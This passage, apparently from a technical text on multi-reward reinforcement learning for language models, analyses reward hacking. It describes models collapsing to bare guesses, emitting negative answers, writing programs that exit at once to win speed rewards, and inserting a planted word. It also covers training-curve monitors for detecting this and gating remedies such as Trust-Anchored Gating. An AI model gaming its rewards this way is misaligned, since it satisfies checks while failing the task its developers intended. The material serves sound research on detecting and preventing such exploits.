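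Dr.GRPO also has no weight that is safe for every prompt, because the largest safe weight falls to zero on prompts the policy can never solve. However, Dr.GRPO's updates on those prompts shrink as the weight does, while GRPO's don't. Since a real policy shares its parameters across prompts, larger updates towards reasoning on easier prompts could outweigh small updates towards guessing on hard ones. The model doesn't capture this effect because it treats each prompt separately.

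### What happened to real models

Li and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the models on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps, combining a correctness reward with one of two secondary rewards. The brevity reward was 1 for responses under 200 tokens. The negative-answer reward, which imitates a flaw in an answer checker, was 1 if the final answer was below zero. Only about 5 per cent of the reference answers are negative.

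The first figure in each cell is pass@4, the share of 1,498 new problems for which at least one of four sampled answers was right. The second is the average length in tokens for the brevity reward, and the share of negative answers for the negative-answer reward.

| Training | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answer, 1.7B | Negative answer, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 / 479 | 0.076 / 497 | 0.140 / 0.7% | 0.076 / 0.5% |
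| Correctness only | 0.481 / 328 | 0.634 / 310 | 0.481 / 3.6% | 0.634 / 3.9% |
| GRPO, equal weights | 0.138 / 9 | 0.220 / 9 | 0.026 / 99.9% | 0.041 / 100% |
| GRPO, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 / 40 | 0.213 / 9 | 0.040 / 99.9% | 0.616 / 4.1% |
| Dr.GRPO, equal weights | 0.174 / 29 | 0.212 / 9 | 0.036 / 100% | 0.039 / 100% |
| Separate normalisation (MO-GRPO) | 0.151 / 9 | 0.217 / 9 | 0.033 / 99.9% | 0.021 / 100% |
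| Lagrange multiplier | 0.140 / 9 | 0.222 / 9 | 0.035 / 99.9% | 0.040 / 91.9% |

When trained on correctness alone, the 4-billion-parameter model reached a pass@4 of 0.634. Adding the brevity reward with equal weight cut this to 0.220 and shortened the model's answers to 9 tokens, which leaves room for a number but no reasoning. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, the model trained with both rewards answered only 1. The model trained on correctness alone used 205 tokens to work out the right answer, 4.

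The equal-weight result follows from maximising the sum of the rewards. On single samples, the collapsed 4-billion-parameter model is correct 20.7 per cent of the time and always brief, for a total reward of 1.21. The model trained on correctness alone is correct 50.3 per cent of the time and brief 19.9 per cent of the time, for a total of 0.70.

With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the comparison reverses, with the collapsed model averaging 0.28 and the correctness-only model 0.47. Training therefore ended at a policy that scores lower even on the weighted sum it was trained to maximise, so the weights were not the whole problem. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model answered only 4.9 per cent of problems correctly in a single attempt. At that rate, 67 per cent of groups of eight contain no correct answer, and in those groups normalisation cancels the small weight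 on brevity.

The same weights almost completely protected the larger model from the negative-answer reward (pass@4 of 0.616) but failed to protect the smaller one (0.040). The larger model may have improved in correctness quickly enough that groups without a right answer became rare before the shortcut spread, though the study does not test this. A team would be unlikely to predict the outcome from the weights.

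Li and colleagues also varied the secondary weight between 0.1 and 0.5 for the smaller model with the negative-answer reward. Every run ended with nearly 100 per cent negative answers and an accuracy of 2 to 3 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for training on correctness alone. A lower weight delayed the shift to negative answers, so a shorter trial could have made the lowest weight look safe.

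### Normalised and constrained variants

Separate normalisation failed in all four settings with equal weights. The proof for equal treatment does not fully cover this method, because it gives each reward its own divisor. In numerical tests, it can protect worked answers when the rewards are compatible enough. When worked answers succeed 90 per cent of the time and groups contain eight answers, guesses cannot displace an established habit of working problems out if η is above 0.18. If worked answers succeed 75 per cent of the time or less, guesses can spread at every tested value of η, up to 0.6.

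The Lagrange multiplier run required at least half of the responses to earn the secondary reward. It started with a weight of 0.5 on that reward and lowered the weight whenever more than half of the responses earned the reward. Once most responses earned it, the weight fell to zero within about 20 steps and training continued on correctness alone. In all four settings, correctness at the end of training was still far below that of the correctness-only run.

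Removing the secondary reward was therefore not enough to undo the collapse. Sampling more answers barely helped a collapsed model either. For the 4-billion-parameter model with equal weights and the brevity reward, accuracy was 20.7 per cent with one sample and pass@4 was 22.0 per cent. Its four samples were usually all right or all wrong, which gives GRPO little to learn from.

The test also put the constraint method at a disadvantage, because it required half of all answers to be negative, which is incompatible with a dataset where 5 per cent of the correct answers are negative. The study did not try requiring a minimum level of correctness, which is closer to what a team would want.

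Adding a KL penalty did not solve the problem at either strength tested. With a coefficient of 0.01, the models still collapsed, and with a coefficient of 1, their accuracy stayed close to its original level. Randomly dropping the secondary reward from half of the groups worked only for the larger model with the negative-answer reward, which was also the only setting where weights of 0.9 and 0.1 had worked.

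A rule that rewarded only responses meeting both criteria also failed. With the brevity reward, a long correct answer received no more reward than a wrong one, and pass@4 fell to 0.142 and 0.219. Li and colleagues' remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating, still rewards long correct answers and is covered with the designs in the next section.

### Programs and other models

The pattern also appeared in programming, where the secondary reward was for speed. One version rewarded programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs can do. The 4-billion-parameter model's pass@4 was 0.459 before training and 0.593 after training on correctness alone. With equal weights on correctness and speed, it was 0.350 under GRPO and 0.372 with separate normalisation. The other version rewarded programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did. Under GRPO, pass@4 fell to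 0.108 for the larger model and to zero for the smaller one, and nearly all their programs exited immediately.

This also happened in larger models. The accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters, stayed close to that of its correctness-only reference for most of a run with the negative-answer reward, then fell to 4.4 per cent, compared with 70.8 per cent for the reference. With a brevity limit of 512 tokens, its accuracy fluctuated and ended at 57.9 per cent.

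Results for two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, were more mixed. The negative-answer reward ruined both under equal weights. With a brevity limit of 128 tokens, some methods trained the models to guess without reasoning, while others trained them to reason within the limit and kept accuracy at 55 to 62 per cent. The Lagrange multiplier runs stayed above 60 per cent. Training on correctness alone reached 76.6 per cent.

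### When to expect this failure

The experiments show that adding a legitimate reward can destroy the main skill, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice. Li and colleagues designed their secondary rewards to test for this effect, and no team would deliberately reward negative answers. The brevity reward is more realistic, though its 200-token limit was strict for problems on which the correctness-only models averaged over 300 tokens.

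The response cap made the main reward hard to earn early on. The Qwen models could write at most 512 tokens, and before training their responses averaged 479 and 497, so the cap probably cut off many solutions before they reached an answer. In the terms of the model, training began with a low ρ, where GRPO is most vulnerable. GDPO's mathematics experiments also combined correctness with a length limit, but that limit was 4,000 tokens, and neither GRPO nor GDPO collapsed.

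The theory also simplifies real training by assuming three fixed kinds of response, following the average update instead of random samples, and keeping ρ constant, whereas a real policy gets better at the task. That improvement should help the main reward, but in the 30-billion-parameter run the model collapsed even after it had become good at the task.

Which model is better also depends on how the team measures success. If it counts only answers that are both correct and under 200 tokens, the collapsed 4-billion-parameter model scores 20.7 per cent and the correctness-only model scores 11.8 per cent. A team that could not use longer answers would prefer the collapsed model, even though it guesses. Most teams would not, but that preference was missing from the reward they used.

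### Planting a reward for an irrelevant word

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) examines how quickly a policy discovers a side reward. Prime Intellect, an AI company, trained Llama 3.2 1B to write short texts that met explicit rules, such as using exactly five sentences and no commas. The training reward was

(1 − w) × score on the rules + w × hidden reward,

where the hidden reward was 1 if the text contained the word "silver". The prompts never mentioned the word. Because it had nothing to do with the task, its frequency showed exactly how far the policy had come to exploit the side reward.

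The researchers kept the topic and the hidden reward fixed and changed how they scored the rules. The table shows how many steps passed before half of the responses contained the word.

| Scoring of the rules | Main reward during training | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| All rules must hold | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule is enough | 1 from the start | 51 |
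| Average over all rules | Rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rises from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The policy exploited the hidden reward soonest when the main reward was too hard to earn or already saturated. In both cases, responses score almost the same on the main reward, so the hidden reward accounts for most of the difference in their total reward. When the policy could still improve on the main reward, exploitation came later but still occurred.

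The difference between 51 and 58 steps is too small to be strong evidence. In a separate experiment, a run without a system prompt took off at step 64, which suggests that such figures vary by several steps. The difference between 38 and 77 steps is more convincing.

Prime Intellect tried to block the exploit with a rule against words containing the letter "v", such as "silver", but the rule made the exploit worse. Many ordinary words also contain a "v", so the main reward became harder to improve, and the policy turned to the hidden reward more readily. A team that adds a check against a known exploit should therefore confirm that the policy can still make progress on the main task.

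Rarity offered limited protection. For stories about an ancient forest, the researchers tried six different hidden words.

| Hidden word | Share of responses before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7 per cent at step 100 and was still rising. Training can only reinforce a behaviour that the policy samples at least once, so a rare exploit needs time to appear. Each update after that makes the exploit more likely. A short pilot run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a longer run will be safe.

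A prompt instruction not to write about metals or metallic colours unexpectedly brought the takeoff forward, from step 64 to step 41 in the 1-billion-parameter model and from step 66 to step 53 in a 3-billion-parameter model. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made the word "silver" more likely, even though the instruction was to avoid them.

These experiments measure how fast a policy finds a side reward more than how much pursuing it harms the main task. A policy can usually write "silver" in a text about exercise and still do the rest of the task, but it usually can't solve a hard mathematics problem in nine tokens.

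### An applied case: scoring résumés

Policies can also respond badly to penalties. *A Mathematical Framework for Custom Reward Functions in Job Application Evaluation* (Jain, Singhvi and colleagues, 2025) describes a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO to score applicants and accept or reject them. Four rewards covered the decision (weighted 0.40), the score (0.20), the match in skills (0.20) and the assessment of experience (0.20).

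In early runs, large penalties made the model too negative about applicants. The researchers responded with milder score ranges, a small learning rate, a KL penalty and a single pass through the data. They give no figures for the failed runs, so readers can't tell how bad the problem was or which change fixed it.

Their final decision reward gives +2 for accepting a qualified applicant, 0 for rejecting an unqualified one, −1 for accepting an unqualified one and −2 for rejecting a qualified one. These values are meant to make rejecting a qualified applicant the worst mistake, but GRPO can remove that distinction. All responses in a group assess the same applicant, so if they differ only in the decision, their total rewards take just two values. The advantages are then the same whether those values are 4 points apart or 1.

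The results are consistent with this. On 104 test applicants, GRPO raised the number of right decisions from 93 to 95. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that wrong acceptances fell from two to zero, while the model still rejected nine qualified applicants, as many as before, even though this was intended to be the worst mistake. The applicants were artificial and the test set was small, so this illustrates how penalties can miss their purpose but is not strong evidence about hiring models.

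### Signs visible during training

The total reward can rise throughout a collapse, so separate curves for each reward are more useful for detecting one. In the mathematics runs that collapsed, the secondary reward climbed towards 1, and then correctness fell. A fast rise in an easy reward is suspicious when the main reward stalls or drops at the same time. The rise alone doesn't prove exploitation, since models also learn legitimate formats quickly.

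The spread of each reward within groups can give an earlier signal. It grows as more responses use an exploit and shrinks once nearly all of them do. In Prime Intellect's runs, the variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of when the word took over.

The standard deviation of a 0-or-1 reward peaks when half the responses earn it, so the peak comes too late to warn of an exploit. The rise before it is more informative, because the standard deviation has already reached 44 per cent of its maximum when 5 per cent of responses earn the reward. Prime Intellect found that the word went from almost no responses to about half within roughly 20 steps, so a team that checks every 50 steps could miss the whole rise.

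Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into an automatic monitor. They score open-ended responses on three learned dimensions of quality and calculate each dimension's share of the total variance within groups. The monitor measures how far these shares have moved from their starting values with the formula

D = Σ (current share) × ln(current share / starting share).

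Suppose correctness starts with 80 per cent of the variance and brevity with 20 per cent. If the shares change to 30 and 70 per cent, D, which measures this change, rises from 0 to about 0.6. When D exceeds a chosen threshold, the trainer lowers the weight of the reward whose share has grown and strengthens the KL penalty.

In tests with an 8-billion-parameter policy, the correction made little difference after one pass through the training data. On a benchmark that compares responses with those of a reference model, it raised the score by 3.67 percentage points after three passes and 8.65 after five. When the threshold was very low, the controller did worse than no controller because it also corrected useful changes.

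A team with separate rewards would face the same difficulty. If accuracy improves from 72 to 94 per cent, the variance of correctness shrinks and brevity's share grows, even if brevity is unchanged. In the example, this healthy improvement would raise D to about 0.2. The monitor is therefore best used as a prompt to check the responses, alongside the average of each reward.

A held-out measure gives the clearest evidence that rising rewards no longer mean better work. *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while its accuracy fell. In such cases, the book recommends starting by checking the individual rewards and auditing the model's behaviour. The test set must be large enough to show a decline. At 50 per cent accuracy, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 questions and about 2 with 500.

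On very hard problems, a policy can collapse without a large drop in accuracy. Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on problems where its initial accuracy was about 6 per cent. With equal weights for correctness and brevity, it reached 17.2 per cent, not far below the 20.1 per cent it reached with correctness alone. But half of the responses from the equally weighted run were no longer than about eight tokens, which a length curve or a few sample answers would have shown immediately.

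Changes in unrewarded features can also help reveal an exploit. When Prime Intellect rewarded the word "Tuesday", the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and the share containing "seven" by 12, because the model began to write a different kind of story. Rewarding "copper", which fits naturally into a forest tale, had almost no such effect. A team can track a few unrewarded features, such as common phrases or the number of reasoning steps, even when it does not know what exploit to expect.

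These checks need to continue until the end of the run, because the 30-billion-parameter model collapsed late in training. The team should also save earlier versions of the policy. In the Lagrange multiplier runs on the Qwen models, hundreds of steps of training did not restore the lost accuracy, so returning to a version from before the collapse is likely to take less compute than continuing to train.

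## Paying a secondary reward only when the main one is earned

Monitoring can detect an exploit only after the policy has begun to use it. A conditional reward removes the incentive in advance, because the trainer counts the secondary reward only when the main one reaches a threshold t:

counted secondary reward = r_sec if r_main ≥ t, and 0 otherwise.

Liu and colleagues recommend this design when one reward is much easier to earn than another. The table shows it applied to four responses from the question-answering example, with correctness and brevity rewards of 0 or 1, both weights set to 1, and t = 1.

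| Response | Weighted sum | GRPO advantage | Total with the condition | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Brief only | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Correct only | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.30 |
| Both | 2 | +1.41 | 2 | +1.51 |

The weighted sum gives a brief wrong answer the same reward as a long right one. If brevity is rewarded only when the answer is right, it doesn't raise the score of a wrong answer and only affects how right answers compare with one another.

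A brevity weight of 0.5 would also have put the long right answer ahead in this group. It would not have helped in a group with no right answer, because GRPO's normalisation cancels the weight there. When brevity is rewarded only in right answers, every response in such a group scores 0 and the update reinforces none of them.

Giving the secondary reward only to correct answers ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, but a correct answer can still have a negative advantage. Suppose six of eight answers are right and brief, one is right and long, and one is wrong. With equal weights for correctness and brevity, the long right answer has an advantage of −0.90. The advantage stays negative as long as the brevity weight is more than 1/6 of the correctness weight, so a conditional reward can still discourage long reasoning that works.

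### The conditional length reward in mathematics

Liu and colleagues tested the condition on DeepSeek-R1-7B, giving the length reward only to responses that were also correct. They used the same correctness reward and 4,000-token limit as in their sweep of the plain length weight. "Overlong" is again the share of responses that exceed the limit, and the averages cover all five mathematics benchmarks.

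| Method | Length weight | AIME accuracy | AIME overlong | Average accuracy | Average overlong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| GRPO | 1.0 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| GRPO | 0.75 | 55.5% | 38.3% | 70.0% | 14.6% |
| GRPO | 0.5 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 70.4% | 17.1% |
| GRPO | 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 70.6% | 20.2% |
| GDPO | 1.0 | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.4% | 4.9% |
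| GDPO | 0.75 | 56.0% | 31.9% | 70.4% | 12.1% |
| GDPO | 0.5 | 57.7% | 32.1% | 70.8% | 12.3% |
| GDPO | 0.25 | 57.7% | 32.8% | 71.2% | 13.8% |

With equal weights, the condition raised GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent and its share of overlong answers from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. The AIME gain is only about 1.4 problems out of 30, but average accuracy also rose, from 68.8 to 70.4 per cent. With the plain reward, every setting left the model less accurate on AIME than it was before training. With the condition, the correctness reward dipped only slightly at the start of training and then recovered, because the model no longer shortened its answers so quickly.

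GRPO gained less from the condition at equal weights. Its average accuracy stayed at 68.3 per cent, while the share of its AIME answers that were overlong rose from 2.1 to 29.2 per cent. With the secondary reward's weight lowered to 0.5, GRPO matched the 70.4 per cent accuracy that GDPO reached with equal weights, but 17.1 per cent of its answers were overlong, compared with 4.9 per cent for GDPO.

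Separate normalisation may explain part of this difference in length. Suppose two of 16 answers to a hard question are right and one of those two is brief. Under GRPO with equal weights, being brief adds as much to a right answer's total reward as being right does. GDPO divides each reward by its own spread. The conditional reward for brevity has a smaller spread here because fewer answers earn it, so being brief counts about 1.4 times as much as being right.

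Lowering the weight had a more consistent effect than it did with the plain reward. Each reduction raised the share of overlong responses on AIME, whereas cutting the plain reward's weight from 0.75 to 0.5 had lowered that share for both methods. But the increase was smooth only for GRPO. Most of GDPO's increase came between weights of 1.0 and 0.75, and the three lower weights gave almost the same result.

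A calculation suggests why the condition relaxes the limit mainly on hard questions. With a plain length weight w, exceeding the limit raises the expected total reward only if it adds more than w to the chance of a right answer. With the condition, it has to add only more than w times the success rate of short answers. If short answers succeed 10 per cent of the time and w is 0.25, longer reasoning has to raise accuracy by more than 2.5 percentage points instead of 25. If short answers succeed 90 per cent of the time, it has to raise accuracy by more than 22.5 points, which is impossible because only 10 points remain. The GDPO results at a weight of 0.25 fit this pattern, with 32.8 per cent of answers overlong on AIME and 5.1 per cent on the easier MATH benchmark.

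It is less clear whether the condition does better than a small enough plain weight. The plain settings left at most 2.1 per cent of answers overlong on average, while the conditional settings left at least 4.9 per cent. These ranges don't overlap, and a plain weight of 0.1 or 0.03 might have given a mix of accuracy and length similar to that of the conditional settings. Liu and colleagues' programming experiments don't test this either, because both methods used the conditional length reward throughout.

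### Trust-Anchored Gating

Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), the remedy that Li and colleagues propose for the collapses in the previous section, has two parts: a rule for choosing the main reward, which they call the anchor, and a gate. For two rewards, the gate is

R = R_main × (1 + λR_sec) / (1 + λ),

where λ sets the size of the secondary bonus. A response that earns only the secondary reward scores 0, because R_main multiplies everything. One that earns only the main reward scores 1/(1 + λ), and one that earns both scores 1. With several secondary rewards, each has its own λ, and the formula sums them in the numerator and the denominator.

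For rewards of 0 or 1, this gate equals the conditional reward with a secondary weight of λ, divided by 1 + λ. GRPO cancels that common factor, so the gate gives the same advantages as the conditional reward. TAG adds a convergence proof and the procedure for choosing the main reward.

The proof has four steps and uses the previous section's model of empty responses, guesses and worked answers. In that model, η is the chance of earning both rewards, and ρ is the chance that a worked answer is right when it does not earn both.

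1. A guess that earns only the brevity reward scores 0, the lowest possible total, so its advantage is never positive.
2. Guesses and worked answers both earn the full reward with probability η. Otherwise a guess earns nothing, while a worked answer earns 1/(1 + λ) with probability ρ. On average, the worked answer leads by (1 − η)ρ/(1 + λ).
3. Raising a response's own reward never lowers its GRPO advantage, so worked answers also have a higher average advantage than guesses, whatever mix of responses the policy currently produces.
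4. Repeated updates therefore drive the share of worked answers towards 100 per cent.

In the earlier example, with ρ at 0.9 and η at 0.1, simply adding the rewards favoured guesses. With the gate and λ = 1, the average reward is 0.10 for a guess and 0.51 for a worked answer. From the same starting mix, worked answers make up 99 per cent of the mix after 395 updates.

The result holds for any positive λ and any finite starting point, provided that ρ is above zero, η is below 1 and the trainer has chosen the right main reward. It also assumes a single prompt, two rewards of 0 or 1, three fixed kinds of response, and updates that follow their average instead of random samples. The proof gives no useful limit on training time. In one calculation with ρ at 0.1 and η at 0.95, worked answers took 1.2 million updates to reach 99 per cent, while the real runs lasted 500 steps.

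### Choosing the main reward from short runs

A team that knows correctness is its main reward can give the secondary reward only to correct answers. When the main reward is unclear, Li and colleagues use short trial runs to choose it.

1. Starting from the same base model, they train one model on each reward alone for 300 steps.
2. Each trained model writes responses to 256 new prompts.
3. For every token, they calculate ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the base model), and they average the result over all tokens. This is the reverse KL divergence per token.
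4. The reward with the smallest average becomes the main reward. They discard the trial models and start the joint training from the base model.

The reasoning is that an exploit is usually something the base model almost never writes, such as a bare guess, so a model that has learned one produces text that is very unlikely under the base model. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the drift was 4.18 with the brevity reward and 1.01 with the correctness reward. On a typical token, the brevity model's probability was about 65 times the base model's, while the correctness model's was less than three times as high.

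The choice of main reward can depend on which model's text is used to measure drift. On text from the base model, the drift was 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness, which would have made brevity the main reward. Text from the base model hardly ever contains the exploit, so the measurement misses it. If a trial model exploits the reward in half of its responses and otherwise behaves like the base model, the divergence on base-model text cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 per response, however strange the exploit is.

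The rule selected correctness as the main reward in all eight settings with the two smaller Qwen models, where the secondary reward's drift was 2.8 to 23 times that of correctness. In each case the researchers already knew which reward should be the main one. Judging by steps and batch size, a trial run uses about 7.5 per cent as much data as the main run. Each reward needs its own trial run, so two rewards add about 15 per cent and seven would add about half.

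The rule can also fail in a way these tests did not cover. If the base model already earns a format reward on every response, every advantage is zero when training on format alone, so the model doesn't change and format has the smallest drift. The rule would then choose format as the main reward, and correctness and brevity would both be secondary rewards gated on it. The trainer would add those two together, which brings back the original problem. Leaving out any reward that barely varies across the base model's responses would avoid this.

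### Results in mathematics and programming

The table compares TAG at λ = 1 with training on correctness alone and with a rule that uses the lower of the two rewards. It covers the mathematics runs with the 200-token brevity reward.

| Model and training | pass@4 | Average tokens | Right and brief | Wrong and brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 4.3% | 7.1% |
| 1.7B, minimum of the two | 0.142 | 9 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
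| 1.7B, TAG | 0.453 | 220 | 16.4% | 38.6% |
| 4B, correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% | 8.1% |
| 4B, minimum of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% | 79.5% |
| 4B, TAG | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% | 37.3% |

On the 4-billion-parameter model, TAG reached a pass@4 of 0.581 with answers 44 per cent shorter than those of the correctness-only model. Adding the rewards with equal weights had reached 0.220. TAG also produced the most answers that were both correct and short. Accuracy fell more on a single attempt, from 50.3 to 43.8 per cent.

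Brief wrong answers became much more common under TAG, even though they score 0. One likely reason is that the model learns to shorten its answers on questions it can solve, then also does so on questions it can't. The gate does not counteract this, because long wrong answers score 0 too.

The choice of λ made little difference, and even a small λ reduced accuracy. With λ between 0.25 and 4, the smaller model's accuracy stayed between 25.4 and 28.2 per cent, compared with 31.0 per cent for correctness alone. No run collapsed.

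TAG performed like correctness-only training when the secondary reward was for negative answers, which can hardly ever be correct. Its pass@4 was 0.494 and 0.632 for the two models, compared with 0.481 and 0.634 for correctness-only training. The 30-billion-parameter model reached an accuracy of 71.1 per cent with the negative-answer reward and 66.3 per cent with the brevity reward, compared with 70.8 per cent for correctness alone.

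The brevity reward lowered the Llama models' scores more. With TAG, they scored 65.7 per cent at 3 billion parameters and 62.7 per cent at 8 billion, compared with 76.6 per cent for both when trained on correctness alone. The Lagrange multiplier runs also stayed above 60 per cent, so TAG's lead over other methods was small.

On programming problems, adding the reward for running in under 60 milliseconds through TAG did not lower pass@4. The smaller model scored 0.355 with TAG and 0.325 with correctness-only training, and the larger model scored 0.595 and 0.593. With only 185 test problems, the three-point difference on the smaller model could easily be chance. Average running time fell from 359 to 307 milliseconds on the smaller model and from 486 to 434 on the larger one. In one example, the TAG model replaced a nested loop with a single pass over the data.

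On the larger model, 21.5 per cent of TAG's programs were correct and faster than the human reference solution, compared with 16.4 per cent when only correctness was rewarded. Plain addition reached 20.1 per cent and separate normalisation 20.8 per cent. Because these two came close to TAG on this measure, TAG's main advantage over them was that it kept the correct programs that were not especially fast.

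### Why taking the minimum does not work as well

Under the minimum rule, a response scores 1 only if it earns both rewards, so the four responses in the first table would score 0, 0, 0 and 1. Like the gate, the rule gives no reward for brevity alone. But it also gives no reward for a long correct answer, so a model can no longer learn to solve problems first and then learn to solve them briefly.

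Before training, less than 1 per cent of either Qwen model's responses were both right and brief. A bare guess is always brief, and by the end of the minimum-rule runs it was right 12.5 per cent of the time on the smaller model and 20.5 per cent on the larger. The correctness-only models, which reasoned, were both right and brief only 4.3 and 11.8 per cent of the time, so guessing scored higher under this rule. TAG reached 16.4 and 33.2 per cent, so better policies existed even by the minimum rule's standard. Training did not find them because it had no reward for the intermediate steps.

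The negative-answer reward causes a different problem under the minimum rule, because so few questions have a negative answer that nearly all groups tie at zero. The smaller model learned slowly and stopped at a pass@4 of 0.387. The larger model's pass@4 collapsed to 0.051, and 76 per cent of its answers were negative.

### Conditions and multipliers in other work

Researchers often use a gate when they want shorter answers. *ERR+* (2026) compares each response's length with its group's average, so that responses to hard questions aren't automatically penalised. It also withholds the bonus from short wrong answers. *HMPO* (2026) multiplies an accuracy score by a length term, which favours correct answers that stay well below an adaptive token budget.

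The same device can serve opposite goals in search agents. *SlimSearcher* (2026) rewards a correct run for using few tool calls, measured against the most efficient run in the batch. *LexiHorizon* (2026) rewards more tool calls, with a bonus of

min(0.005 × number of calls, 0.15) × accuracy reward.

The bonus stops growing after 30 calls and never exceeds 15 per cent of the accuracy reward. Because the bonus is multiplied by the accuracy reward, an answer with half the accuracy reward gets half the bonus. This suits a graded main reward better than a threshold, which would deny the bonus to an answer just below it as well as to a completely wrong one.

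Some designs rank more than two rewards. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025), on agents that repair software, ignores lower-priority rewards whenever a higher-priority one is negative. *ToolRLA* (2026) instead puts compliance first by using a large penalty. Format, correctness and efficiency can add up to 3, and breaking a compliance rule subtracts 10, so an answer that earns all 3 points but breaks a rule scores −7.

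Under GRPO, such a large penalty can mask differences in the other rewards. Suppose four of eight responses score 3 and four score 2, giving advantages of +1 and −1. If one of the 2s also breaks a rule and drops to −8, the advantages of the remaining 3s and 2s become +0.50 and +0.21. The update still prioritizes compliance, but it now also reinforces the remaining 2s.

*H²R* (2026) is a rare direct test of the gate. Its hard gate gives a right answer 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for its process score, and a wrong answer 0. On a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, accuracy was 45.65 per cent with this gate, 41.30 per cent with a softer one and 39.13 per cent with none. The rate of wrong answers with a high process score was 0, 18.7 and 34.2 per cent respectively. These rates are stronger evidence than the accuracy figures, which match 21, 19 and 18 right answers out of 46, so the accuracy gap may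 be only two or three problems.

*What Broke & Why* adopts the same design after the search-agent failure described in the previous section. It argues that changing the weights would only move the exploit elsewhere, because the agent could still earn each reward independently. It instead passes the behavioural rewards through a smooth gate that depends on correctness.

### Objections to the gate

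When no response in a group is correct, a gate withholds the secondary reward from all of them, so the group contributes nothing to training. This is no worse than training on correctness alone, but it means the secondary reward can't help the model get started. Format is the clearest example. If the checker can read answers only from correctly formatted responses, a model that hasn't learned the format never earns the main reward, so it never receives a format bonus that depends on correctness either. Teaching the format first or leaving the format reward outside the gate avoids this problem.

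Open-ended tasks may have no obvious main reward. If a team values a story's originality and coherence equally, gating one on the other imposes a priority the team doesn't have. Li and colleagues leave tasks with several main rewards, or none, to future work. A sharp threshold can also be too crude for a quality that comes in degrees. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) trains models with a reward that penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and also rewards helpfulness, so that a model can give a partial answer instead of refusing.

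A more serious objection is that the gate is only as reliable as the main reward. If the checker accepts a wrong answer, that answer earns the main reward and becomes eligible for the secondary ones too. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) had such a flawed main reward. Its score for recognising emotions rose when the model listed more emotion words, because extra words made a match more likely and synonyms were not penalised. To address this, *AffectGPT-RL* multiplied the accuracy score itself by a penalty for long lists.

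Another option is to multiply the main reward by the score from an independent check. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a verifier with a discriminator, a model trained to distinguish the policy's outputs from human demonstrations. In bug fixing, adding the two scores worked about as well as multiplying them. In a coding task where the verifier was easy to exploit, multiplying did much better, because the total fell to zero once the discriminator detected the exploit. For scores of 0 or 1, multiplying gives the same result as the minimum rule. Multiplying works only if legitimate correct answers usually pass the second check. A discriminator that rejects them would leave the policy with as little to learn from as the brevity limit did.
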